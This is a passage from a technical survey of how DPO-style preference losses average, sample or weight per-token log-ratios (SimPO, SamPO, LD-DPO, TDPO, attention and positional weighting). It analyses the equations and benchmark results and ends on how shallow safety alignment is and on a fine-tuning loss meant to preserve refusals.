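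Some methods known for other features also average over tokens. RRHF applies a ranking loss to average log-probabilities. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, taking each response's probability to be the exponential of its average log-probability. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the preferred response has the higher average, ORPO's preference term is close to a reference-free DPO loss with length normalization. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, sums log-ratios in its published form, but the widely used TRL library averages them, so two results labeled IPO may come from different objectives. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, averages the implicit reward in every preference loss it defines.

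### The gradient and the scale of $\beta$

Differentiating the length-normalized loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{LN}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\bar m)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right].$$

SimPO's gradient has the same bracketed terms with a different coefficient. Each token's coefficient includes a factor of one over the length of its response, so the token weights of a response add up to $\beta\sigma(-\bar m)$ whether it has 100 tokens or 300. Meng et al. and Zhao et al. both explain that averaging should restrain length because this factor stops long sequences from dominating the update.

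The one-over-length factor also weights the two responses in a pair differently. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, training lowers the log-probability of each rejected token with three times the coefficient it uses to raise each preferred token. This includes the end-of-text tokens, so training discourages the early stop more strongly than it encourages the late one. The factor therefore does not push toward short outputs on every pair. It also affects any opening words the two responses share. Their gradients cancel under the summed loss, but the averaged loss lowers the opening's probability when the preferred response is longer and raises it when the preferred response is shorter.

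Averaging also changes the effect of a given $\beta$. For two responses of $n$ tokens each, the averaged loss with coefficient $\beta$ equals the summed loss with coefficient $\beta/n$. A developer who used $\beta = 0.1$ with sums would need $\beta = 30$ with averages to get the same loss on 300-token responses. No single value reproduces the summed loss on data of mixed length, because $\beta = 5$ with averages corresponds to 0.05 with sums at 100 tokens and 0.005 at 1,000.

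Published values of $\beta$ reflect this difference in scale. Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1 to 3.5 for its normalized version. *Limite 1B* uses $\beta = 5$ with averages, as does *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, follows that recipe and uses 5 for all but one of its models. (It also incorrectly calls the original DPO objective inherently length-normalized, when that objective uses sums.) *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses only 0.5 to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, but some of its responses are only seven or eight words long.

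Training can fail if $\beta$ is left at a value meant for summed log-probabilities. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* reports that SimPO collapsed when trained for three epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. This is probably because, even if the preferred response leads by a full unit of log-probability per token, the score difference is only 0.1, so $\sigma$ stays near one half and the loss keeps pushing the responses apart almost as strongly as at the start. A small $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, but the Adam optimizer offsets most of this by rescaling gradients by their recent size. In *Tulu 3*, four runs of length-normalized DPO that differed only in $\beta$ had average benchmark scores of 46.8 at $\beta = 2$, 53.4 at 5, 55.2 at 10 and 55.7 at 15.

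### Reward per token

With $\beta = 5$, length-normalized DPO gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of 0.10, so A ranks higher despite its smaller sum. Appending 100 filler tokens with a log-ratio of zero to A would leave its sum at 5 but halve its average. Averaging therefore lowers a response's score whenever an added token has a log-ratio below the response's current mean.

Averaging also prevents a policy from increasing the margin through length alone. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset are usually longer. A policy that raises the log-ratio of every token in every training response by the same amount $k$ adds $\beta k(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the summed margin of each pair without learning anything about content, but the averaged margin does not change. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* gives this kind of reason for normalizing, saying that length alone would otherwise be enough to win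 its 447 pairs about style.

Averaging removes the shortcut but makes the preference harder to fit when annotators prefer the long response. If they chose B over A, the summed scores are already in the right order. With averaging, B's log-ratio must exceed 0.05 per token, or 15 in total. Unless the policy lowered A's score instead, it would have to make B more than 3 million times as likely as under the reference model, up from 400 times.

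With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, this effect has an exact form. The best fit to Bradley–Terry labels makes each margin equal to the difference in rewards. Hence $\beta$ times the average log-ratio equals $r(x,y) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right).$$

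In ordinary DPO, the exponent is $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. In averaged DPO, the length multiplies the reward, so averaging inflates the probability of long responses with rewards above $c(x)$ and suppresses long responses with rewards below it. For example, suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses: a good and a bad one at each of two lengths, 100 and 300 tokens. The good responses have a reward of 1 and the bad ones −1, so the labels contain no preference for length. Summed DPO keeps the share of long responses at 50%. Averaged DPO with $\beta = 5$ raises it to about 66%, nearly all of it on the good long response.

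*Limite 1B* claims that averaging keeps the preference signal from favoring shorter or longer responses. This holds for the score of a fixed pair, but not for the policy that fits the scores. The model's results suggest that its responses may have grown longer. Its preference data paired reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter model with traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. After this stage, accuracy on the BeyondAIME mathematics benchmark fell from 57.2% to 52.3% when answers could run to 64,000 tokens, but rose from 59.4% to 66.0% when they could run to 128,000. Four of seven benchmarks fell at the shorter limit, and all seven rose at the longer one. Longer traces that overran the shorter limit would explain this pattern, although the two sets of evaluations also ran different numbers of requests at once. Without a comparison run that summed over tokens instead of averaging, any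 growth in length could equally come from the data.

### Removing the average from SimPO

Meng and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two setups. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on dialogues and then trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setup, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses to each prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. Their main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Because such judges tend to favor long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

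Without length normalization, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in the Mistral Base setup and from 32.1% to 19.1% in the Mistral Instruct setup, below plain DPO in both. Raw win rates fell by similar amounts, and the models produced long, repetitive text. Answers became 22–26% longer in three of the four combinations of setup and benchmark. In the fourth, Mistral Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, answers became 6% shorter but the win rate fell furthest, so verbosity does not explain all of the damage.

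Summing raw log-probabilities puts longer responses at a disadvantage from the start, a problem DPO does not have. If every token has probability 0.5, a 300-token preferred response starts with a log-probability of −208 and a 100-token rejected one with −69. If the rejected response's log-probability does not change, training has to raise the preferred response's average token probability to about 0.79 to put it ahead. When the preferred response is the shorter one, the margin is already large, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training. Measurements by Meng and colleagues are consistent with this. The model trained without length normalization gave a lower average log-probability to preferred responses that were shorter than the rejected ones. Its average log-probability also rose steeply with length, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

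The ablation is therefore strong evidence against summing when there is no reference model, but it provides little evidence about DPO, which sums log-ratios instead. The choice of $\beta$ may also have affected the result, since the appendix to *SimPO* lists the values searched for each competing method but none for this variant.

### Adding the average to DPO

After readers asked for the comparison, Meng and colleagues added length normalization to DPO. It helped in the Mistral Base setup and hurt in the Mistral Instruct setup. They attribute the difference to response length in the data, since preferred responses tend to be longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback but not in the pairs sampled from the chat model. If they are right, averaging helps when preferred and rejected responses differ systematically in length and does little otherwise. In the Base setup, normalized DPO came within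 half a point of SimPO's length-controlled win rate, so averaging alone could account for most of SimPO's lead over DPO there.

RainbowPO complicates this account. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs sampled from the model itself and chose $\beta$ separately for the normalized loss. In the reported comparison, this loss produced outputs about 10% shorter than plain DPO did, and the paper reports shorter outputs regardless of $\beta$. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.4 points, and the raw win rate did not change.

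Zhao and colleagues then added two more components. One scales the margin according to the reference model's uncertainty about a pair's tokens. The other multiplies the reference model's contribution by a factor $\alpha$ and adds a fixed target margin of $(1-\alpha)\gamma$, so that $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha = 1$ gives length-normalized DPO. An intermediate value did better than either. Adding a target margin to ordinary DPO had not helped, so they interpreted $\gamma$ in SimPO as a crude substitute for the missing reference model. When they removed one component at a time from the finished method, removing length normalization hurt performance the most and made outputs 12% longer.

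The clearest evidence against averaging comes from the attention-weighted variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues proposed in May 2026. Their method weights each token's log-ratio by how much attention the model pays to it when judging the pair, and scales the weights to sum to the response's length. In the normalized version, the weights sum to 1 instead. Huang and colleagues compensated by raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0. This 400-fold increase roughly offset the smaller weights, since the average response was about 360 tokens long. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaging lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded out of 10, from 7.19 to 6.79. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical queries, the win rate fell from 52.1% to 44.6%.

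Huang and colleagues suggest that the averaged loss maximizes reward per token but lowers the total reward of the response. This fits the arithmetic of A and B, but they offer it as speculation and tested only one model and one rescaled $\beta$. Another possible explanation is how the evaluations treat length. Averaging raised their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered the raw one, as shorter answers would. Meng and colleagues note that Arena-Hard does not correct for length and may favor long answers.

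The table lists the AlpacaEval win rates from these comparisons, all of which keep the reference model. The benchmark's judge and the training recipes differ between papers, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Comparison | Length-controlled win rate, sum → average | Raw win rate, sum → average |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral Base | 15.1 → 21.0 | 12.5 → 17.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral Instruct | 26.8 → 21.7 | 24.9 → 20.9 |
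| Zhao and colleagues, DPO | 41.9 → 44.3 | 42.3 → 42.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, full RainbowPO | 45.7 → 51.7 | 42.4 → 47.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, attention-weighted DPO | 60.8 → 62.0 | 58.3 → 55.7 |

Averaging improved four of the five length-controlled win rates, but only two of the raw ones by more than a fraction of a point.

### Comparisons with tuned baselines

*Tulu 3* compares several losses by training on UltraFeedback from an early fine-tuned checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. The best length-normalized DPO run reached 57.3, against 55.2 for DPO and 52.9 for the better of two SimPO runs. But the developers tried six settings of the normalized loss and only one of DPO, which favors the normalized loss. The best normalized run also lasted one epoch, while the DPO run lasted three. Among normalized runs with DPO's learning rate and number of epochs, the best scored 55.7, half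 a point above DPO. These results are a good reason to choose the normalized loss for that project, where it was the only one to beat the starting checkpoint, but they are weak evidence that averaging itself accounts for the two-point gap.

Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU hours on a fairer test. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, searching learning rates, epochs and $\beta$ for DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO. They then scored answers to a different set of prompts with a separate reward model. At their best settings, the methods were nearly equal in quality, with DPO averaging a score of 1.6 and the other two within 0.05 of it. But DPO's answers averaged 120 tokens, while those of length-normalized DPO were 16% shorter and those of SimPO 23% shorter. Good results were also easier to find with the two averaged losses, because a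 larger share of the settings searched performed well. The software cut answers off at 256 tokens, which limits how much verbosity the test could reveal.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared SimPO with DPO on the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checkpoint from the Tulu 3 project. The preference pairs ranked answers from a 3-billion-parameter model above answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The hyperparameter search for SimPO covered four learning rates and four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Across eleven benchmarks, SimPO averaged 62.4 and DPO averaged 63.4. Most of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1, while SimPO was slightly ahead on the two coding benchmarks. Besides averaging over tokens, SimPO drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. It does show that whether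 SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the data and the starting model.

### The effect of length control on the verdict

Which loss wins can depend on whether the evaluation corrects for length. In two comparisons with DPO, SimPO's benefit was shorter answers at about the same raw win rate. Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. Both methods then had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter and its length-controlled win rate was 53.7%, against 48.2% for DPO. Zhao and colleagues tuned both methods for three epochs of training and found raw win rates of 44.6% for SimPO and 43.9% for DPO, and length-controlled win rates of 48.4% and 43.7%. When they replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, DPO had the higher raw win rate, 58.2% against 56.5%.

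That is a benefit if the extra text in DPO's answers is padding. If some of it is useful, the length-controlled figure understates DPO's quality, because the regression adjusts for length but not content. Readers could reasonably choose different losses from the same results, depending on whether they want thorough or short answers.

Averaging over tokens does not guarantee short outputs, and length control does not explain every advantage SimPO has over DPO. In the Mistral Base setup, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's, and SimPO led on both measures.

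### Averaging without a KL guarantee

A loss that averages over tokens no longer follows from the KL-penalized reward objective used to derive DPO. Length-normalized DPO still uses the reference model, but it keeps the policy less close to that model as responses get longer, because the effective coefficient is $\beta/|y|$. SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so it does not discourage the policy from drifting on text outside the training pairs. Meng and colleagues concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

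They reply that they measured a reasonably small KL divergence on preferred responses when they trained with a small learning rate and varied data. Ahrabian and colleagues found that, at the best settings, KL divergence from the starting model was 26% lower for length-normalized DPO than for DPO, and 21% lower for SimPO. Part of that reduction comes from length, because their measure sums log-ratios over the generated tokens, and the models trained with averaged objectives generated fewer tokens. Dividing by average length gives a per-token divergence about 12% lower than DPO's for length-normalized DPO and about 3% higher for SimPO. The case for averaging is therefore stronger when the objective keeps the reference model, and Ahrabian and colleagues recommend length-normalized DPO where drift could harm other abilities.

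The KL penalty behind DPO did not prevent such harm. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. In later SimPO runs on the same model, scored with a different GSM8K test, the drop in accuracy depended mostly on the learning rate. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 57.4% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but only to 77.9% at $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The lower learning rate also produced a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 38.8% compared with 53.7%. This trade-off did not appear with Gemma-2-9B, where SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and left the mathematics score almost unchanged.

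## Sampling tokens and weighting them by position

Dividing by length rescales every token in a response by the same factor. Other successors of DPO choose which tokens enter the sum, or give tokens within one response different weights. Most of them score a response by

$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\, d_t$$

and use the difference $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ as the margin in the DPO loss. DPO sets every $w_t$ to 1, and length-normalized DPO sets it to $1/|y|$.

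### Drawing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, make the two sums equally long by sampling. Take a pair with a 300-token response and a 100-token one. The policy and the reference model read both responses in full, which gives a log-ratio for every token. SamPO then draws 100 tokens at random from the longer response, keeps all 100 tokens of the shorter one, and adds up each set:

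$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} d_{w,t} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} d_{l,t}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|).$$

The 200 undrawn tokens still serve as context for later tokens, but they add no term to the loss in that step.

To show that DPO depends on length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. Before this training, the model averaged 49.69.

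| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

In the middle row, DPO averaged 9.1 points below SamPO, and 5.6 of those points come from IFEval, which checks instructions such as writing more than 400 words. DPO scored 6.00 on it and SamPO 33.93. SamPO's average of 49.73 is almost exactly the starting score, so on these pairs it prevented the collapse but did little to improve the model. The gap in the last row is too small to interpret, because another DPO run on the full dataset averaged 52.80.

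The collapse may come from the uniform-shift shortcut described earlier. The shift would be downward here because every preferred response is shorter. Drawing the same number of tokens from each response removes the shortcut, as averaging does.

The main comparison used all of UltraFeedback. In the table, "average" is the mean over the five benchmarks, and "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The output lengths also come from AlpacaEval 2.

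| Method | Tulu2-13B: average | LC | Tokens | Llama3-8B: average | LC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.69 | 9.99 | 262 | 61.09 | 22.92 | 421 |
| DPO | 52.80 | 15.02 | 372 | 62.76 | 23.20 | 422 |
| SimPO | 50.52 | 7.84 | 336 | 64.06 | 31.29 | 375 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 17.60 | 339 | 64.18 | 32.01 | 375 |

On Tulu2-13B, SamPO's answers were 9% shorter than DPO's but still 29% longer than the starting model's. On Llama3-8B, DPO had not lengthened the answers, yet SamPO shortened them by 11% and gained almost nine points. In a sweep over $\beta$ on the same model, with one epoch of training, the amount of shortening depended on how far the policy could move: answers averaged 424 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$, 420 at 0.1 and 317 at 0.01. Park and colleagues had seen the opposite trend with summed DPO, where smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

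Results with Pythia 2.8B were less uniform. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), SamPO won 82.8% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model and averaged 113 tokens, while DPO won 74.5% and averaged 250. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so many of DPO's answers must have reached the limit. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO won more often than DPO (65.7% against 61.0%) but wrote longer summaries (70 tokens against 54). SimPO's answers on HH-RLHF averaged only 14.77 tokens. Lu and colleagues cite a reply that said only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred answer offered links. GPT-4 still favored SimPO's answers 78.9% of the time, so the problem would not have been visible from the win rate alone.

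In the largest test, thirty human annotators marked a 72-billion-parameter model's answers on reading comprehension, logic and role play as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers rose from 70.0% before preference training to 72.0% with DPO and 78.2% with SamPO. Most of SamPO's lead came from the logic problems.

### What random sampling keeps and loses

As the example of A and B showed, drawing the same number of tokens from each response amounts to ranking by the average. SamPO's expected margin is

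$$\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_t d_{w,t} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_t d_{l,t}\right).$$

This is the length-normalized DPO margin multiplied by the length of the shorter response. The multiplication keeps SamPO's margin at roughly the scale of a summed margin, so the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 still works.

Sampling also adds noise. Suppose response B's 300 log-ratios still average 0.02 but have a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum of 100 drawn tokens then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4, so B's sum exceeds A's sum of 5 in nearly a quarter of draws. A decisive token in B, such as a wrong number, has a one-in-three chance of entering the loss in each epoch. If the tokens are redrawn every epoch, there is a 30% chance that it never enters the loss in three epochs.

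Lu and colleagues argue that the variation is useful because averaging erases differences among tokens. They compared SamPO with an averaged variant that multiplies the difference in averages by the mean length of the pair. On Tulu2-13B, SamPO scored 52.99 on the five benchmarks and 17.60% on AlpacaEval 2, against 52.40 and 14.53% for the averaged variant. SamPO's answers were also longer, at 339 tokens against 283. Changing the random seed moved the win rate of a related SamPO run by about one point, so the three-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is probably real, but sampling may not be the cause. For a pair of 300 and 100 tokens, the averaged variant multiplies by 200 and SamPO by 100. The averaged variant therefore has a larger effective $\beta$ on pairs of unequal length, which could also explain the gap. Testing a deterministic average scaled by the shorter length would separate the two explanations.

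Selecting the tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of random tokens lowered the win rate to 14.34%. This selection reintroduces a dependence on length because a longer response has more tokens that could be among the largest.

### Discounting the tail of the longer response

In LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues set the discount on the longer response's extra tokens with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $n = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$, they raise the probability of each token after position $n$ to the power $\alpha$. Applied to both models, this gives the score

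$$s(y) = \beta\left(\sum_{t \le n} d_t + \alpha \sum_{t > n} d_t\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives DPO, and setting $\alpha = 0$ truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one. In the comparison of A and B (at $\beta = 1$), B scores $2 + 4\alpha$ and A scores 5, so B ranks higher only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.75.

Across six starting models, LD-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate over DPO by 1.9 to 5.3 points and shortened answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 8% to 39%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, it reached a win rate of 44.0% with 308 tokens per answer, compared with 40.2% and 393 tokens for DPO and 40.8% and 368 tokens for SamPO. The lead is probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for their own method but ran most competing methods at one stated setting. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for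 Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, most of the shortening had happened by $\alpha = 0.5$. Complete truncation was never best, so the tail of a long response evidently carries some information about why the annotator chose or rejected it.

Applying the discount to only one response of each pair also shortened answers. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, discounting only preferred responses cut the average answer to 352 tokens, and discounting only rejected ones cut it to 351. These nearly equal results fit poorly with the paper's theory that verbosity comes mainly from long preferred responses.

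### A KL term for every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the weights at 1 and add a term at each position. Their method, TDPO, begins with the token-action view and defines a token's advantage as its value minus the average value of the tokens the reference model might have produced there. At the optimum, the value of a token is $\beta d_t$ plus a normalizing constant for that prefix. The average of $d_t$ under the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so the subtraction removes the constant and leaves

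$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Big[d_t + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The first version of TDPO puts this score into the DPO loss. The added term makes the score average zero at every position on text from the reference model, so length alone no longer lowers it, whereas length tends to lower DPO's implicit reward. But the loss also falls when the KL divergence grows along the preferred response, so it encourages drift from the reference model there and restrains drift along the rejected response.

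Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances reward and diversity better than DPO on movie-review and dialogue tasks. In reruns by others, TDPO's results range from little different from DPO's to much worse. *TGDPO* (2025), which guides DPO with token-level rewards, found TDPO's performance very close to DPO's. Lu and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates of 11.5% for TDPO and 15.0% for DPO on Tulu2-13B, and 24.6% and 23.2% on Llama3-8B. Huang and colleagues found the widest gaps, with TDPO at 12.0% and DPO at 22.9% on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model, and 37.7% and 49.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took DPO's settings from an earlier search that did not cover TDPO, which may account for part of the difference.

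### Weighting by attention

In their own method, from May 2026, Huang and colleagues take the weights from the content of the responses. They show the starting model both responses to a prompt and ask it to name the better one in a single token, "A" or "B". They then read off how much attention that verdict token pays to each response token in the last layer, average over the model's attention heads, and repeat with the order of the responses swapped. After scaling so that the weights $a_t$ of each response sum to 1, the score is

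$$s(y) = \beta |y| \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} a_t\, d_t.$$

The factor $|y|$ keeps the total weight the same as in DPO. Dropping it gives the length-normalized version discussed in the previous section. In the preferred responses of the Llama-3-8B-Instruct data, the heaviest token typically has more than 30 times the average weight. Words of judgment such as "Yes" and "False" rank high, as do the first halves of negations such as "doesn't".

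Attention weighting improved on DPO in some benchmarks, but not consistently. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 49.0% to 60.8% and the MT-Bench score from 6.73 to 7.19, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 54.0% to 52.1%. On the fine-tuned base model, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 38.5% to 49.7% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 21.6%.

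Language models give a large share of their attention to the start of a text, whatever it contains, and here the first token alone received 8–13% of a response's weight. Huang and colleagues reset its weight to the average. Leaving the extra weight in place slightly lowered three of four scores and raised the fourth, the length-controlled win rate, from 60.8% to 61.1%. The paper reports, however, that it lowered all four.

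### Weights that decay with position

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, favor early tokens on purpose. They set $w_t = \gamma^{t-1}$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$s(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \gamma^{\,t-1} d_t.$$

The best value in their experiments was 0.98, which halves the weight about every 34 tokens. They trained three models on pairs sampled from the models themselves and ranked by a reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

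| Starting model | DPO | SamPO | SimPO | Temporal decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 47.6 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 53.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 |

On UltraFeedback's original responses, the gains over DPO were 2.2 to 5.1 points. Human evaluators compared 200 pairs of AlpacaEval 2 answers from the Gemma models and preferred the decayed version in 116 pairs and DPO in 48, with 36 ties. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell less with the decayed version. For Llama3, it fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, compared with 70.5% after DPO and 57.5% after SimPO.

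These are some of the strongest results for any token weighting, but they do not isolate the effect of position. At $\gamma = 0.98$ the weights of a 100-token response add up to 43 and those of a 300-token response to 50, so decay also removes most of the difference in total weight between long and short responses. It shrinks the margin too, because a 300-token response has a sixth of the total weight it has under DPO. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods, so some of the gain could come from a smaller effective $\beta$.

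They support their reading with runs at $\gamma$ slightly above 1, which did worse than DPO. These runs also change more than the direction of the weighting, because they make long responses dominate. At $\gamma = 1.01$, a 300-token response would have a total weight of about 1,880, compared with about 170 for a 100-token one. A cleaner experiment would fix the total weight of each response and compare rising, falling and flat weights.

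Shao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far a policy trained with decay falls short of the optimum. Let $H$ be the maximum length, $R$ the largest possible token reward, $S$ the sum of the decay weights and $\varepsilon$ the average mismatch between the trained and optimal next-token distributions. The bound is

$$2R(H - S) + 2RS^2\varepsilon.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the bound is smallest at $S = 1/(2\varepsilon)$, provided this value lies between 1 and $H$. The first term measures the reward that decay ignores, and the second measures accumulated error. The bound does not assume that early tokens carry more information about quality, so it is a stronger justification for reducing the total weight than for favoring early tokens.

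Two other schedules, tested on Gemma2, give no weight to the end of each response. One drops the weight to zero abruptly and the other lowers it linearly. Their length-controlled win rates were 54.7% and 54.5%, respectively. Shao and colleagues write that both do worse than DPO, but their tables show both scoring higher than DPO on three of four measures and lower on MT-Bench. A slower, power-law decay scored 71.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 66.4% for exponential decay, and produced longer answers.

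### Training on the first part of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much preference information the opening of a response contains. They cut off the rest of each response in the preference pairs, trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the shortened pairs, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of labeled comparisons.

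| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 67.1 |

People wrote the responses in SHP, so the pattern is not limited to text from language models. Accuracy changed more within individual categories than it did overall. With half of each Skywork response removed, accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 81% to 73%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 78%. RLHFlow's gain comes almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. An increase that large suggests that the reward model had learned something misleading from the full responses.

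DPO behaved similarly. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full Skywork responses raised its length-controlled win rate from 21.45% to 24.90%. The win rate was 25.19% after training on the first half of each response, 23.51% with the first third, and 21.13% with the first quarter, no improvement over the starting model. On these datasets, the first half of a response is usually enough to learn the preference, but the first few tokens are not. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

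### Where uniform weights change the policy

The case for early tokens began with a measurement. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests, each paired with an unsafe answer, and compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them. At every position $k$ they fed both models the same prefix of the unsafe answer and computed

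$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. Later work by Shao and colleagues and by Qi, Qiu and colleagues found the same decline in divergence between DPO models and the models they were trained from, on ordinary instructions.

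*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains how a loss with equal weights can produce such unequal changes. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own unnormalized score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so the derivative is 0.9 for a token at 0.1 and 0.05 for a token at 0.95. Once a refusal has begun, the untrained model already predicts much of its continuation, so the later tokens produce small gradients. The same holds for a rejected answer, whose later tokens are predictable from its opening, so training hardly changes their probabilities.

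Their theorem makes this precise for the ordinary fine-tuning loss and for DPO. If every token after some position has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient of the next-token distribution there is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Real text meets that condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests with both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound no longer restricts anything. Their account plausibly explains why later positions change less, but it does not show that those changes must be near zero.

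*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes instead that the training signal weakens at later positions because they depend on longer contexts. This explanation is less convincing because, in a transformer, the loss at every position passes through the same number of layers, and a late token to which the model assigns low probability can still produce a large gradient.

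### Constraining early tokens more

Qi, Panda and colleagues used their measurement to design a loss for a developer who wants to fine-tune a chat model on a new task without eroding its refusals. Let $d_t$ be the log-ratio to the chat model before fine-tuning. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma(\beta_t d_t),$$

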